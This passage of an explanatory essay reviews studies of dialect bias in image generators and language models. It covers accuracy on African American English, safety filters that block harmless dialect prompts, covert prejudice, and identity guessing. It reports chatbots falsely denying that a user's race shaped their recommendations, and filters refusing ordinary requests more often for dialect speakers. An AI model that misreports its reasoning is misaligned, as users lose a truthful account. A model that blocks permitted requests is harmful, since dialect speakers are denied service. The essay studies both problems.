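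With short prompts, OpenAI's gpt-image-1 (released in April 2025) averaged 88.6 out of 100 for MAE and 65.5 for AAE, a drop of 26%. People also rated a 5% sample of the output, and the drops in their ratings correlated closely with the automatic ones (0.97).

| Model | Short prompts, five dialects | Short prompts, AAE | Detailed prompts, five dialects | Detailed prompts, AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
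| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 26.7% | 20.7% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 32.3% | 30.6% | 21.3% | 14.8% |
| DALL-E 3 | 24.4% | 19.0% | 13.3% | 8.9% |
| DALL-E 3 with prompt rewriting | 18.3% | 22.1% | 10.8% | 11.9% |
| gpt-image-1 | 19.2% | 26.1% | 11.0% | 13.7% |

Extra context helps. A model is more likely to draw "kicks" as shoes if the prompt says a girl is wearing them. The drop in performance also varies widely by dialect. With short prompts, gpt-image-1's performance fell only 5% on British English but about 26% on each of AAE, Chicano English and Indian English. Prompt rewriting reduced DALL-E 3's average drop but made its results for AAE worse.

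AAE speakers got more accurate pictures from gpt-image-1 than from Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose AAE score on short prompts was 60.7. But the MAE score rose much more, from 76.5 to 88.6, so the gap widened. Whether this is progress depends on whether we care more about the accuracy AAE speakers get or the gap between them and MAE speakers.

Every DialectGen prompt is built around a dialect word, but many real prompts won't contain one, so the 26% drop in accuracy doesn't apply to everything AAE speakers ask for. Other prompts will contain several dialect words, which lowers accuracy further. In a separate test of 100 Indian English prompts, FLUX.1 [dev]'s accuracy fell by 34% with one dialect word and 46% with two or three.

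The most likely cause is that models rarely see these words in training. Zhou and colleagues counted them in LAION-2B, a large public collection of captioned web images. For AAE words with no separate mainstream meaning, the dialect word made up an average of 9% of the combined uses of that word and its standard equivalent, compared with 37% for British words. Words like "whip", which also have a mainstream meaning, had their AAE meaning only 3% of the time. Chicano and Indian English words had even lower percentages, and these dialects have the largest drops on most models. The count doesn't cover who appeared in the pictures, so it can't be used to test the claim that AAE captions tend to accompany pictures of darker-skinned people.

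### Grammar matters much less for accuracy

Zhou and colleagues also used software to rewrite 300 MAE prompts with AAE grammar and ran them on three models. Accuracy fell by 0.7% to 1.5%, compared with 23% to 31% when they changed a word instead. Some of their printed examples, such as "A fish big and fresh", aren't typical of AAE, so the test may measure the effect of unusual grammar in general more than that of AAE. Still, if unusual grammar of any kind lowers accuracy so little, genuine AAE grammar probably doesn't lower it much either.

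This is almost the reverse of the skin-tone result from Williams and colleagues, where small grammatical changes altered who appeared in the picture. The two studies used different models, but together they suggest that misunderstanding and dialect shift are largely separate problems, so a model could learn every AAE word and still draw darker-skinned people when a prompt uses habitual "be".

### Teaching the encoder dialect words

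Translating prompts into MAE first is only a partial remedy. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 do this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average dialect score rose from 57.8 to 64.6. Language models often translate dialect sentences well, but a product has to process every prompt without knowing which are in dialect, and some of the errors are bad. In Singaporean English "blur" can mean confused, and one rewrite turned a confused student into "a blurry guy". Another expanded "two kids opening ang pow" (red packets) into a scene of Chinese New Year, which pushed the generator towards lion dances, fireworks and crowds that the user hadn't asked for.

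Zhou and colleagues got better results by retraining the text encoder. They gave it pairs of prompts and adjusted it until its embedding of the dialect prompt matched the original encoder's embedding of the MAE prompt. The quantity to minimise, averaged over the pairs, is

1 − cos(new encoding of dialect prompt, original encoding of MAE prompt)

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, so a perfect match gives zero. Used alone, this method taught the encoder dialect meanings but made it worse at mainstream ones. An encoder that has learned to read "whip" as "car" may do so even when the prompt is about a lion tamer.

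The researchers therefore added two safeguards. One keeps the embedding of an ambiguous word close to the original when the prompt clearly uses the word's mainstream meaning. The other keeps the similarity between ordinary captions and a set of reference images about the same as before.

| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Dialect prompts | Ambiguous words, mainstream meaning | Ordinary captions |
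|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5 translation | 64.6 | 71.1 | 74.3 |
| Retrained encoder, no safeguards | 78.0 | 46.3 | 67.1 |
| Retrained encoder, both safeguards | 77.7 | 71.2 | 74.8 |

The original model scored 77.9 on the MAE versions of the dialect prompts, so the repair closed almost all of the gap. For AAE alone, the score rose from 60.1 to 72.6, compared with 72.9 for MAE. Training took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

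Zhou and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test words out of the training prompts. If the same words appeared in both, the result shows that an encoder can learn the dialect words it was trained on, but not that it can handle new ones. Slang changes quickly, so a developer might have to repeat the training often.

### What the repair may do to the people

The researchers measured accuracy before and after the repair, but not who appeared in the pictures. The repair probably changes the people too, because a generator receives a prompt only in its encoded form. If "brinjal" and "eggplant" have nearly the same encoding, everything in their pictures should become more alike.

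In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues informally observe that FLUX.1 [dev] placed "A man selling eggplant" in more upscale, decorated surroundings than "A man selling brinjal", and that the people in the "brinjal" images had darker skin. They give no counts and call for a systematic study. If the difference is real, repairing the model would probably give the brinjal seller more upscale surroundings but also lighter skin.

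Someone who objects to the poorer surroundings would welcome the first change. But a user in India who wanted an Indian market would get the correct vegetable and lose the market, which the unrepaired model got right. The repair would in effect extend the mainstream default, which can be badly skewed, to everyone. Developers could avoid spreading the skew by correcting the default before they align other dialects with it.

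This is an inference from how the method works, and nobody has tested it. Comparing skin tone in images from the original and repaired encoders would show whether it holds for dialect words. The effect on prompts with dialect grammar is harder to predict, because the training pairs differed only in vocabulary.

### Harmless prompts that safety filters block

A user can also get worse service from a model that understands the request perfectly, if a safety filter steps in. For their 2026 audit, Kim and colleagues turned 2,400 ordinary photo captions into harmless image prompts and had GPT-5.4 rewrite them in five dialects. Besides the NSFW-T filter, they tested other kinds of protection such as PromptGuard, which adds a learned safety instruction to the encoded prompt. For PromptGuard, they counted how often the picture matched the request clearly less well with the protection than without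 it:

| Variety | Harmless prompts that NSFW-T flagged | Harmless prompts that PromptGuard disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 15.6% | 20.2% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 43.6% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 49.8% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 42.1% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 47.2% |

NSFW-T flagged only some dialects more often than MAE. PromptGuard did worse on all five dialects than on MAE, which looks more like a general difficulty with unfamiliar wording. Its figures are also rougher, because a poorer match can come from a change of style or layout as well as from censorship. A third method, Safe Latent Diffusion, steers the image away from harmful content as the generator removes noise. It disrupted fewer than 1% of harmless prompts in every variety, so safety measures don't have to disadvantage dialect speakers.

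Random typos served as a control. Typos that moved the encoded prompts as far as AAE did changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate by only 0.03 percentage points, while AAE raised it by 16.8 points. NSFW-T counts any score above 0.5 as toxic. One prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in MAE, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE.

But the AAE version of that prompt also adds that the boy is "doing a sick jump trick and stuff". In another example, an unmade bed became "all messed up". "Sick" and "messed up" are informal English that people of any background might use, and a filter could react to them without reacting to AAE. The typo control can't separate these explanations. A better control would be a casual MAE version of each prompt.

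This concern is greater because no native speakers checked the machine translations. Kim and colleagues had a second model translate the dialect prompts back into MAE, and automatic scoring showed little change in meaning or toxicity. However, translating back may have removed the added slang.

They propose training filters on more dialect. They trained new versions of the same type of filter to test this. When all the training examples were in MAE, the false alarm rate for the other dialects differed from the MAE rate by an average of 11.5 points. The difference disappeared when the same number of examples was split equally among all six varieties. Even 1% dialect data reduced it to about 0.1 points, but with 0.5% it was 5 points and varied a lot between runs.

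These results probably overstate how well the balanced filter works. It classified nearly all the prompts correctly, but the harmless ones came from one collection and the harmful ones from another, so it may have learned to tell the collections apart rather than to recognise harm. The principle still seems sound, and a developer could test it on prompts from real users with little effort.

Some filters also missed more harmful requests when the wording was in dialect, so simply making filters more lenient isn't a complete solution.

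Kim and colleagues conclude that Stable Diffusion 1.4's generator is itself "largely dialect-agnostic" because dialect hardly changed how toxic its unfiltered images were. However, they measured sexual, violent, hateful and similar content, not skin tone. Williams and colleagues found the dialect shift in the same model, and both results can be true, since darker skin doesn't make an image toxic.

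### Dialect prejudice in language models

A picture can match the request, pass every filter and still demean someone, for example by putting AAE speakers in menial jobs or run-down rooms. The best evidence that AI systems connect dialect with such ideas comes from text. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted an experiment from sociolinguistics called the matched guise, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. They gave a language model a tweet in AAE or its MAE translation and asked what the author was like, without mentioning race. For a word x, such as "lazy", the association with AAE is the average over many pairs of

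log [ P(x | "a person who says *AAE tweet* tends to be") ÷ P(x | "a person who says *MAE tweet* tends to be") ]

A positive value means the model links the word more strongly with AAE. Across 12 versions of five models, the strongest associations included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". They were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that psychologists had recorded in surveys going back to 1933. Yet when the researchers mentioned African Americans explicitly, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave only positive words, such as "brilliant".

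The models also matched AAE speakers with less prestigious jobs. Cook, soldier and guard were among the jobs most closely linked with AAE, and psychologist, professor and economist were among those linked least. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted AAE speakers in 68.7% of cases and MAE speakers in 62.1%. Appalachian English and text with random errors didn't produce the same associations, so the pattern wasn't a general bias against non-standard English. Larger models understood AAE better but showed more prejudice against it. Training on human feedback improved what models wrote when African Americans were explicitly mentioned, but barely changed the associations with dialect.

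In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) looked at ordinary replies instead. They sent GPT-3.5 informal messages in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers to rate the replies. The native speakers rated replies to the other eight varieties as, on average, 19% more stereotyping, 25% more demeaning and 15% more condescending than replies to standard American and British English. AAE was a partial exception, since its speakers didn't find the replies more stereotyping and were among the least likely to find them demeaning.

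The two studies don't contradict each other. Hofmann and colleagues forced the models to judge a stranger from a single tweet, which brings out associations that may rarely surface when a model answers a friendly letter. An image prompt falls between these two tasks because the generator has to invent a person, including their clothes and surroundings, but isn't asked to judge the writer.

Both studies used models that are now old. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three newer ones, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4, on the same tweets. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The researchers measured the gap between the MAE and AAE ratings with Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A value of 0.5 is a medium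 effect and 0.8 a large one.

When the models rated tweets one at a time, they scored MAE as more articulate by about 0.6 to 0.7, while most other gaps were smaller. When they rated both versions together, most gaps grew, by an average of 52% in DeepSeek-V3. Naming the dialects often increased the bias in side-by-side ratings further, although it slightly reduced the bias of two models when they rated tweets singly. Older models, by contrast, had shown the least bias when race was explicit.

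An image generator handles one prompt at a time, so the smaller gaps for single tweets are a better guide here than the side-by-side results, which matter for hiring tools that rank applicants. Kondapally and colleagues also tried retraining Llama to give AAE tweets the ratings it had given their MAE versions. This reduced the gap for about half of the traits and increased it for others, with no consistent benefit when the model compared tweets side by side.

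A different approach is to have one model draft an answer and others criticise and revise it. *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) reports that this reduced dialect stereotypes in suggested names, jobs and adjectives for every model tested. A language model graded the answers, so it would be useful to know whether dialect speakers agree with its grades.

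Stereotypes also differ between dialects. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) had ten open models assess possible tenants, neighbours and roommates from what they said. The word "shady" was 74% more probable as a description of a neighbour after AAE than after MAE. For Nigerian Pidgin, "foreign" rose most, by 135%. Nigerian Standard English, which has much higher prestige, attracted fewer negative words than MAE.

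The average effects behind these percentages were small, only modestly larger than those of a meaningless change, such as whether the person likes red or blue. Some opposites also became more probable together. For a roommate who spoke AAE, the probability of "dirty" rose by about 32% and that of "clean" by about 23%, so most of the rise in "dirty" may not be an insult. The findings are better evidence of which stereotypes are associated with which dialect than of how strong those associations are.

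### Whether the prejudice reaches the pictures

A language model's associations could affect an image if the model is the text encoder or rewrites the prompt. For example, a rewriter that linked AAE with low-status work could change "a person who be working late" to "a night guard in a car park", and the generator would draw what the new prompt describes.

No published study appears to have tested whether dialect prompts produce more demeaning images by recording the clothes, surroundings and occupations of the people shown. The eggplant seller is the closest thing to evidence, but it comes from one pair of prompts in one model. Claims that dialect has this effect therefore rest on analogy with text and with prompts that explicitly name a group.

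Measuring skin tone can't fill this gap, because viewers also respond to other details. In the user study in *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?* (2025), participants treated backgrounds, props, posture and clothing as signs of stereotyping. Researchers can measure such details reliably. In *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025), six people rated each image on questions such as how tight or revealing the outfit was, and their agreement was high.

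A dialect study could use that method, with raters who don't know which prompt produced which image. It would need prompts that leave the job open, to test whether AAE leads to more cooks and fewer professors. It would also need prompts that name the job, to test whether asking for a surgeon in AAE produces a shabbier operating theatre. Each prompt would need a casual MAE version too, since informal wording might by itself produce cheaper clothes and messier rooms. Researchers would need roughly 700 independent images per dialect to have a good chance of detecting a rise in low-status jobs from 10% to 15% of images, and the methods already used for skin tone can easily handle that many.

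## May a system act on an identity the user did not state?

A generator could understand every dialect word, draw everyone with dignity and still choose the skin tone of the people in its images by guessing who the user is. Whether this is acceptable depends on how accurate the guess is and whether the user would agree to its use. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots, whose users may state their identity, hint at it or write as they normally do.

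### Stating race, hinting at it and writing in dialect

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked seven chatbot models to recommend universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some of their roughly 120,000 requests gave no sign of the user's race. Others stated it ("keep in mind, I am Black"), mentioned something linked with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, or used the grammar of a group's dialect. The researchers then looked up who lives or studies in each recommended place. For a list of places R and a racial group g, they calculated

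Mean share(R, g) = average over R of (members of g in the place ÷ everyone in the place)

If a chatbot recommends three neighbourhoods that are 10%, 20% and 60% Black, the mean share for Black users is 30%.

Stating a race changed the recommendations most. Hints had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect had a minimal effect that was only occasionally statistically significant, though elsewhere the paper reports no significant effect of dialect alone. The researchers mainly changed grammar, so dialect vocabulary might have had more influence. But *DrawL* also changed mostly grammar and found a clear shift in skin tone, so the effect of dialect on a chatbot may not predict its effect on an image generator.

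Dialect did seem to affect the reasons the chatbots gave. Students with the same grades and money worries heard more about part-time work if they wrote in a Black dialect, and more about lenient admissions if they wrote in a Hispanic one. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers searched for the words most strongly linked with each group, and such a search will always find some.

White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, because the default recommendations already resembled those for users who said they were White. Other users had to reveal more to get recommendations that reflected their group. Users don't necessarily prefer such recommendations, since a Black student may not want to attend a mostly Black university. Stating a race could also narrow the options. When users said they were Black, Llama 3.1 70B recommended neighbourhoods that contained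 only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended contained over half.

### What chatbots say about their own assumptions

The researchers then asked, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" The chatbots usually answered yes if the user had stated a race other than White. If the user had only hinted at it, the chatbots acknowledged an influence at most 7.7% of the time.

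Many of the denials look false. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had no information about identity, the neighbourhoods it recommended were 11.3% Black on average. For Black users, the figure was 17.8% when it denied that race had played a part and 46.8% when it acknowledged that it had. But GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations had almost the same Black share when it denied an influence (11.18%) as when it had no information about identity (11.17%). A denial could also be true in a narrow sense, if the chatbot went straight from a community organisation to the neighbourhoods around it. A chatbot's explanation is itself generated text, not a record of how it reached its answer.

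Kantharuban and colleagues propose that a system should personalise its answers by identity only when the user wants this, and otherwise fall back on neutral assumptions. It should always disclose any influence identity had, and users should be able to control that influence. By this standard, a user who writes "keep in mind, I am Black" invites the chatbot to consider race, but one who only writes "finna" doesn't. The neutral fallback is the difficult part, because the default answers in their experiment were closest to those White users got. A developer who applies the rule to images also has to decide what mix of people is neutral.

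### How often the guess would be wrong

A made-up example shows how unreliable a single dialect feature can be. Imagine that 10% of users speak AAE and use a certain form in 30% of their prompts, while the other 90% use it in 2% of theirs. If everyone writes equally often, 1,000 prompts divide like this:

| | With the form | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE speakers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 18 | 882 | 900 |
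| Total | 48 | 952 | 1,000 |

AAE speakers are 15 times as likely to use the form, yet 18 of the 48 prompts that contain it (37.5%) come from people who do not speak AAE. A system that relied on the form to identify AAE speakers would also miss 70 of the 100 prompts they wrote.

Guessing skin tone adds more errors because some African Americans don't speak AAE and some AAE speakers aren't African American, as *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) points out. If 90% of the AAE speakers and 10% of the other users have dark skin, about 29 of the 48 prompts come from someone with dark skin, so a guess of dark skin would be wrong 40% of the time.

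The cue becomes even less reliable when other groups borrow the slang. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2023) notes that Gen Z slang comes disproportionately from Black and LGBTQ communities and quickly goes out of fashion. Ilbury and Walcott, in *'Gen Z language? Y'all mean AAVE'*, describe how people have appropriated African American Vernacular English (another name for AAE) as an "internet vernacular". Some TikTok users call its features "internet language", and others object that this label hides where they came from. If the other 90% of users in the example began using the form in 5% of their prompts instead of 2%, they would write 60% of the prompts that contain it. A generator trained before this change would still treat the form as a stronger cue than it now is. "Finna", which shifted skin tone most in *DrawL*, is probably easier to borrow than habitual "be".

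Combining cues would help a system identify AAE speakers more accurately. If people used two such forms independently, only about 4% of the prompts containing both would come from people who don't speak AAE. But someone who borrows one form from social media is likely to borrow others, so the real figure would be higher.

People who speak both dialects pose a different problem. *DrawL*'s lead author, for example, could ask for the same picture of a doctor in either dialect. Kantharuban and colleagues note that most speakers of other dialects can switch to standard English in formal settings. A system that guessed identity from dialect would therefore classify the same person differently at work and at home.

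The errors may also affect some users more than others. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) tested how well language models work out a user's preferences from earlier conversations. The models were right 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a common stereotype and 33.0% when it went against one. When they had to separate someone else's preferences from the user's own, they were right 17.5% of the time. An image generator makes a similar mistake if it gives the writer's presumed skin tone to a stranger in the picture.

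### Different cues for the same identity

If a model formed a single idea of the user's race and acted on it, every cue to that race should have much the same effect. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts asking three models for medical, legal or salary advice. The right answer never depended on race. They indicated that a user was Black by stating it, giving the user a first name common among Black Americans, adding an earlier conversation with a Black user or translating the request into AAE.

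They measured how much each cue changed the answer to each prompt, then compared the cues. The changes caused by names and by stated race had a correlation of about 0.84, where 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. The correlation between dialect and the other cues averaged only 0.49.

The cue even affected which group got the better outcome. In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues gave clearly opposite results, and in six, dialect went against the majority of cues. An audit that uses only names can therefore be wrong about AAE speakers. Likewise, we can't infer from *DrawL* how a generator would treat Black users who reveal their race in some other way.

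The researchers also had the models guess the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for 99.3% of the prompts that stated the user was Black, but for only 9.7% of those in AAE. OLMo-2 never guessed "Black" for AAE prompts, yet dialect created differences of between 4% and 8% in its advice, larger than in the other models' advice. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that a model's guess may not reveal everything it has picked up about the user. But dialect also changes features such as reading level, which predicted the advice in all nine combinations. Even if a developer forbids a model to infer race, the model could therefore still treat AAE speakers differently.

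### Finding the influence inside a model

Since a chatbot's own account is unreliable, researchers have looked for the influence in its internal activity. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, had five fairly small language models recommend films after conversations containing cues such as foods, hobbies and cultural references. Each conversation had a neutral twin without the cues. Nobody stated their race, gender or age. The researchers subtracted the activity in one conversation from the activity in the other:

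ΔA = A(with cues) − A(neutral)

This difference was often larger when the recommendations changed more, with correlations of up to 0.87. All five models changed their recommendations in response to cues linked with Black users, but none did so for cues linked with White users, which again suggests that the default already suited White users.

The researchers then tried to remove the influence of a cue in three of the models. They averaged ΔA over many conversations to find a typical direction, v, and subtracted that direction from the model's activity, h:

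h′ = h − α(v · h)v

With α = 1, this removes the direction exactly, and higher values go further. At α = 5, in conversations with cues to both race and age, Qwen3-8B recommended about 0.6 fewer films associated with the user's presumed race in a list of five.

On one measure, this worked up to nine times as well as telling Qwen3-8B to ignore demographics. With another model, that instruction sometimes pushed the recommendations further towards the stereotype. But the measure is how far the recommendations moved away from those for the cued group, so it also counts changes that have nothing to do with stereotypes. The number of stereotyped films, a stricter test, fell significantly in only seven of 18 settings, and the influence of the other cue stayed the same in only three of those seven. Removing race from Qwen3-8B's activity also weakened the effect of age, which could be a real loss if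 the user is a child who needs suitable films.

Yan and colleagues don't claim that the models first infer who the user is. They regard the method as a way to study the problem, not a finished remedy. It would also need to be adapted to image generators and to dialect grammar.

Stating an identity doesn't always prevent a wrong guess. In one test by Neplenbroek and colleagues, users gave their gender and then talked about things stereotypically linked with another gender. A classifier applied to Llama's internal activity predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. When users had not stated their race, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to "What is my race?" Yet after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian topics, Llama included Korean street food and K-pop in a story about "a cultural festival from my culture".

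### Whether users gave the information for this purpose

A guess about a user's identity could be accurate and still use information in a way the user never agreed to. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a way to test this. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy. To judge whether a flow is appropriate, we need to know whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is and on what terms it is shared. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about an illness in confidence, and the doctor would break those terms by telling the patient's employer.

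When someone types a prompt, they send a company a description so that it can make a picture. The dialect comes with the words, and the company needs it to understand them. The user's race is a different type of information, which they haven't sent. Nissenbaum argues that being able to derive a fact doesn't cancel the norms that protect it, so on her view the company can't defend itself by saying it only inferred the user's race from words they chose to type. The retailer Target, for example, used shopping records to work out which customers were pregnant. Customers may accept that a shop knows what they bought and still object to it working out that they are pregnant.

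Mainz (2022) disagrees. Under the "Inference Principle" in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. If Smith tells a friend who is a doctor that he is on dialysis, the friend may conclude that Smith's kidneys have failed, even if Smith didn't realise this would follow. The alternative has the odd result that someone who knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican might have to cover his ears whenever his neighbour talked about owning one.

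This is a good argument against blaming a system for noticing dialect. But the principle covers making an inference, not acting on it. Mainz accepts that discriminatory conduct may violate people's rights even if the thoughts behind it don't. He also assumes the inferences are correct, which a guess from one dialect feature often wouldn't be.

The objection to a dialect shift is therefore mainly about how the company uses the prompt, since it receives the same prompt whether or not it lets dialect change the doctor's skin tone. Use isn't one of the five parts of Nissenbaum's test, although she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded" that it may need to be added.

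On this theory, a use that departs from existing norms can still be justified if it serves the people affected, wider moral values and the purpose of the activity. An image tool is meant to give users the picture they want, and guessing a user's identity rarely helps with that unless the user appears in the picture.

Image tools are too new to have settled norms. Diamantis explains in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that in such cases the theory of contextual integrity looks for an older practice that resembles the new one. The closest may be an illustrator who works from written instructions. Clients would expect the illustrator to understand "whip" but would probably be surprised if the illustrator used their grammar to decide what the surgeon looked like. A company could instead compare its tool to a personal stylist, who is supposed to pick up on a client's background. Diamantis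 warns that courts using the theory would tend to favour companies, which have the money and experience to argue for the comparison that suits them. Users' own accounts of what they expect would be better evidence than either comparison.

The theory also has trouble with a system that never identifies anyone. Nissenbaum says that raw data such as mouse clicks can escape privacy norms because they seem to have no meaning, even if a company can use them to treat people differently. OLMo-2's response to AAE raises a similar difficulty because the model may never have identified the user's race. We can still ask whether users would accept the effect, so the developer's responsibility shouldn't depend on showing that the model made that identification.

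### Four policies for an image tool

A developer could have the tool ignore dialect except where it affects the meaning of the request. Nobody would then get a picture based on a wrong guess about their race, and users wouldn't have to do anything extra. But everyone would get the default, which is a poor result if nearly all the people it shows are white. The policy is also hard to carry out, because an instruction to ignore demographics can backfire and translating prompts into MAE can lose part of their meaning.

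Asking the user avoids guessing, provided the tool doesn't use dialect to decide whom to ask. In the example of 1,000 prompts, a tool that asked only when a prompt contained the dialect form would interrupt 48 times, 18 of them for people who don't speak AAE, and would skip most prompts by people who do. Asking everyone would mean 1,000 interruptions, and an answer about skin tone would still leave age, gender and clothing open. A question about the picture, such as "What should the doctor look like?", is less intrusive than one about the user's race. Asking is most worthwhile when the user is in the picture, since they know the answer and a wrong guess would make the image useless.

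Under an act-and-disclose policy, the tool would use its guess about the user's identity and tell the user. This saves effort for people who like the result, but dialect's effect on a single image is hard to disclose accurately. If dialect raised the number of dark-skinned doctors from 15 to 40 in 100 images, about 15 of those 40 would have appeared anyway, and the tool can't identify which. The disclosure could state only that dialect had raised the chance of a dark-skinned doctor, and the developer would have to establish that with paired prompts, not by asking the model.

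The message itself could offend. Few people would like to be told that the doctor in their picture has dark skin because of how they write, and some participants in the study by Lucy and colleagues found even correct guesses "creepy". The disclosure also wouldn't reach people who later see the picture elsewhere. Evidence on how users would react is limited. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of the effects of personalised language models over time, used only attributes that people had stated and calls the effect of inferred ones "an important gap".

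Many Black Americans wanted to choose when a chatbot writes in AAE, and a preference setting gives users that kind of choice over images. It also comes closest to the informed consent that Jin and colleagues ask about, and most easily meets the test of contextual integrity, because users supply the information for this purpose. The setting should describe the pictures rather than the user, since "show a wide mix of people" reveals less than "I am Black" and gives the company less sensitive information to store.

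Many people would never set a preference, though. A fixed preference will also be wrong for some requests, so the prompt has to take priority. A preference that the tool infers from earlier prompts is another guess. Kantharuban and colleagues criticise OpenAI's memory feature on similar grounds, because it was on by default and users had to search its stored notes to learn what it had recorded about their identity.

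A tool could combine these policies by varying the people it depicts by default, letting users set a preference, and asking users when the image is meant to include them. Acting on a guess from dialect would then save very little effort, and the tool would still guess wrong about some users.
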